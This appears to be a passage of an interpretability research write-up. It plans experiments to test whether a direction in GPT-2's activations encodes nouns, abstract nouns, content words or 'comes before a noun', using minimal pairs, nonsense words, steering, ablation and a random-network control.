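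We first need a large sample of text with part-of-speech tags, from several sources such as news, fiction and web forums. GPT-2 splits some words into several tokens, so we take the activation at the last token of each word, where the model has processed the whole word. Then we sort the words into equal-sized groups by the component of their activations along the direction, and plot the share of nouns in each group. If the direction is a noun feature, this share should rise steadily with the component in every source.

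We can use the same tokens to compare labels. With the proportions assumed earlier, a perfect abstract-noun direction would have a correlation of 1 with the label "abstract noun", 0.46 with "noun" and 0.23 with "content word". We can also report precision and recall for each label at several thresholds. To tell abstract nouns from concrete ones, we could use published ratings of how concrete people find different words.

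One test uses minimal pairs, such as "a run" and "to run", where the same word is a noun in one and a verb in the other. If a direction depends only on word identity, the activations at "run" have the same component along it in both. But a direction that responds to "comes after *a*" would distinguish the two, so we also need pairs in which the previous word is the same, such as "They timed her run" and "They made her run". The sentences have to differ before the tested word, because GPT-2's activation at a word doesn't depend on later words.

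Words with both noun and verb uses can distinguish the four readings. "Hammer" can be a concrete noun or a verb, and "hope" can be an abstract noun or a verb. If the direction means "noun", both words should have a larger component along it when used as nouns. If it means "abstract noun", only "hope" should. If it means "content word", the component should differ little between the noun and verb uses of either word. If it means "comes before a noun", the verb uses should often have the larger component, because "to hammer" is more likely than "a hammer" to be followed by a noun such as "nails".

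We can test the label with nonsense words, because GPT-2 can't have memorised a part of speech for a word like "dax". We can compare "She picked up the dax" with "She started to dax", again at the last piece of the word. It's important to use the same nonsense word in both sentences, because GPT-2 will probably split it into unusual pieces, and the word-continuation attractor, which responds to such pieces, points partly in the same direction as the abstract-noun attractor. To test the abstract-noun reading, we could compare "the dax" in the first sentence with "a strong sense of dax".

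A low score for a nonsense word such as "dax" in noun position wouldn't by itself refute the noun label. GPT-2 may not represent "dax" as a noun until a few words later, or it may represent only familiar words as nouns.

We can test the label "noun feature" by generating a thousand continuations with steering and a thousand without, then counting the nouns with an automatic tagger. Vaintrob's labels came partly from samples selected out of 24. If each continuation had 50 tokens and a fifth of them were nouns, the share of nouns in a set of 24 would have a standard error of at least 1.2 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between two such sets could easily be chance. With a thousand continuations in each set, a difference that size would almost certainly not be chance, unless the counts varied greatly from one text to another.

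A steering test also needs a prediction of what should change. If the network uses the direction to mark the current token as a noun, steering with it shouldn't simply produce more nouns, because the token after a noun is often a verb, a preposition or a comma. A direction for "comes before a noun" should produce more nouns. The cleanest test is to steer at a single token and add up the probabilities of all possible nouns as the next word. If the abstract-noun direction does make GPT-2 write more abstract nouns, as Vaintrob reports, that is some evidence against the label "this is a noun".

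For comparison, we should steer with random directions that raise the prediction loss by the same amount. A tagger can make mistakes on broken text, so a person should check its tags on a sample of the steered continuations.

Next we delete the component along the direction and look at the minimal pairs again. GPT-2 should normally predict different next words after "They timed her run" and "They made her run". If it uses the direction to distinguish nouns from verbs, deleting the component at "run" should make those predictions more alike. We could also swap the components between the sentences, as Roger did for gender, and see whether the predictions swap.

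The control is to delete random directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the noun direction. Ordinary random directions would be too weak a control, because the attractors overlap with the directions of greatest variance. If deleting the noun direction has a larger effect than deleting at least 95 of 100 matched directions, the effect is unlikely to be general damage. Deleting the component along the noun direction at every later layer as well would make it harder for the network to rebuild the information.

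**A random network.** We train a noun probe on a GPT-2 with random weights, run the flow from that probe and repeat the tests that only read activations. The probe may do well on tagged text by recognising words. It may even pass the "a run" and "to run" test, since random attention layers still mix some information from the previous token into each activation. The pairs with "her run" should be much harder for it. We can't compare steering and removal this way, because a random network's predictions are meaningless.

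### Results that would refute each reading

Each of the four readings of "noun feature" makes at least one prediction that could turn out to be clearly wrong.

| Reading | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Is a noun | Verbs have components as large as concrete nouns do, or "hammer" has the same component as a noun and as a verb |
| Comes before a noun | "The" and "my" have smaller components than the nouns that follow them |
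| Is a content word | Nouns have much larger components than equally common verbs |
| Is an abstract noun | "Bicycle" and "hammer" have components as large as those of "freedom" and "hope" |

The second reading already looks doubtful for the abstract-noun attractor. The word "the" nearly always comes shortly before a noun, yet the "the" attractor points in almost exactly the opposite direction from the abstract-noun attractor. The second reading could still be right for the "the" attractor or for the original probe.

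The results might also be graded, with abstract nouns highest, then concrete nouns, verbs, and "the". None of the four labels would then be exactly right. "Noun" would still be a reasonable approximation if the gap between concrete nouns and verbs were large, but "abstract noun" would be better if most of the drop came between abstract and concrete nouns.

The original probe and the attractor could also need different labels. If the original probe responds equally to "bicycle" and "freedom" but the attractor responds only to "freedom", the flow has moved the probe from one property to another, and the attractor's label doesn't describe the original probe.
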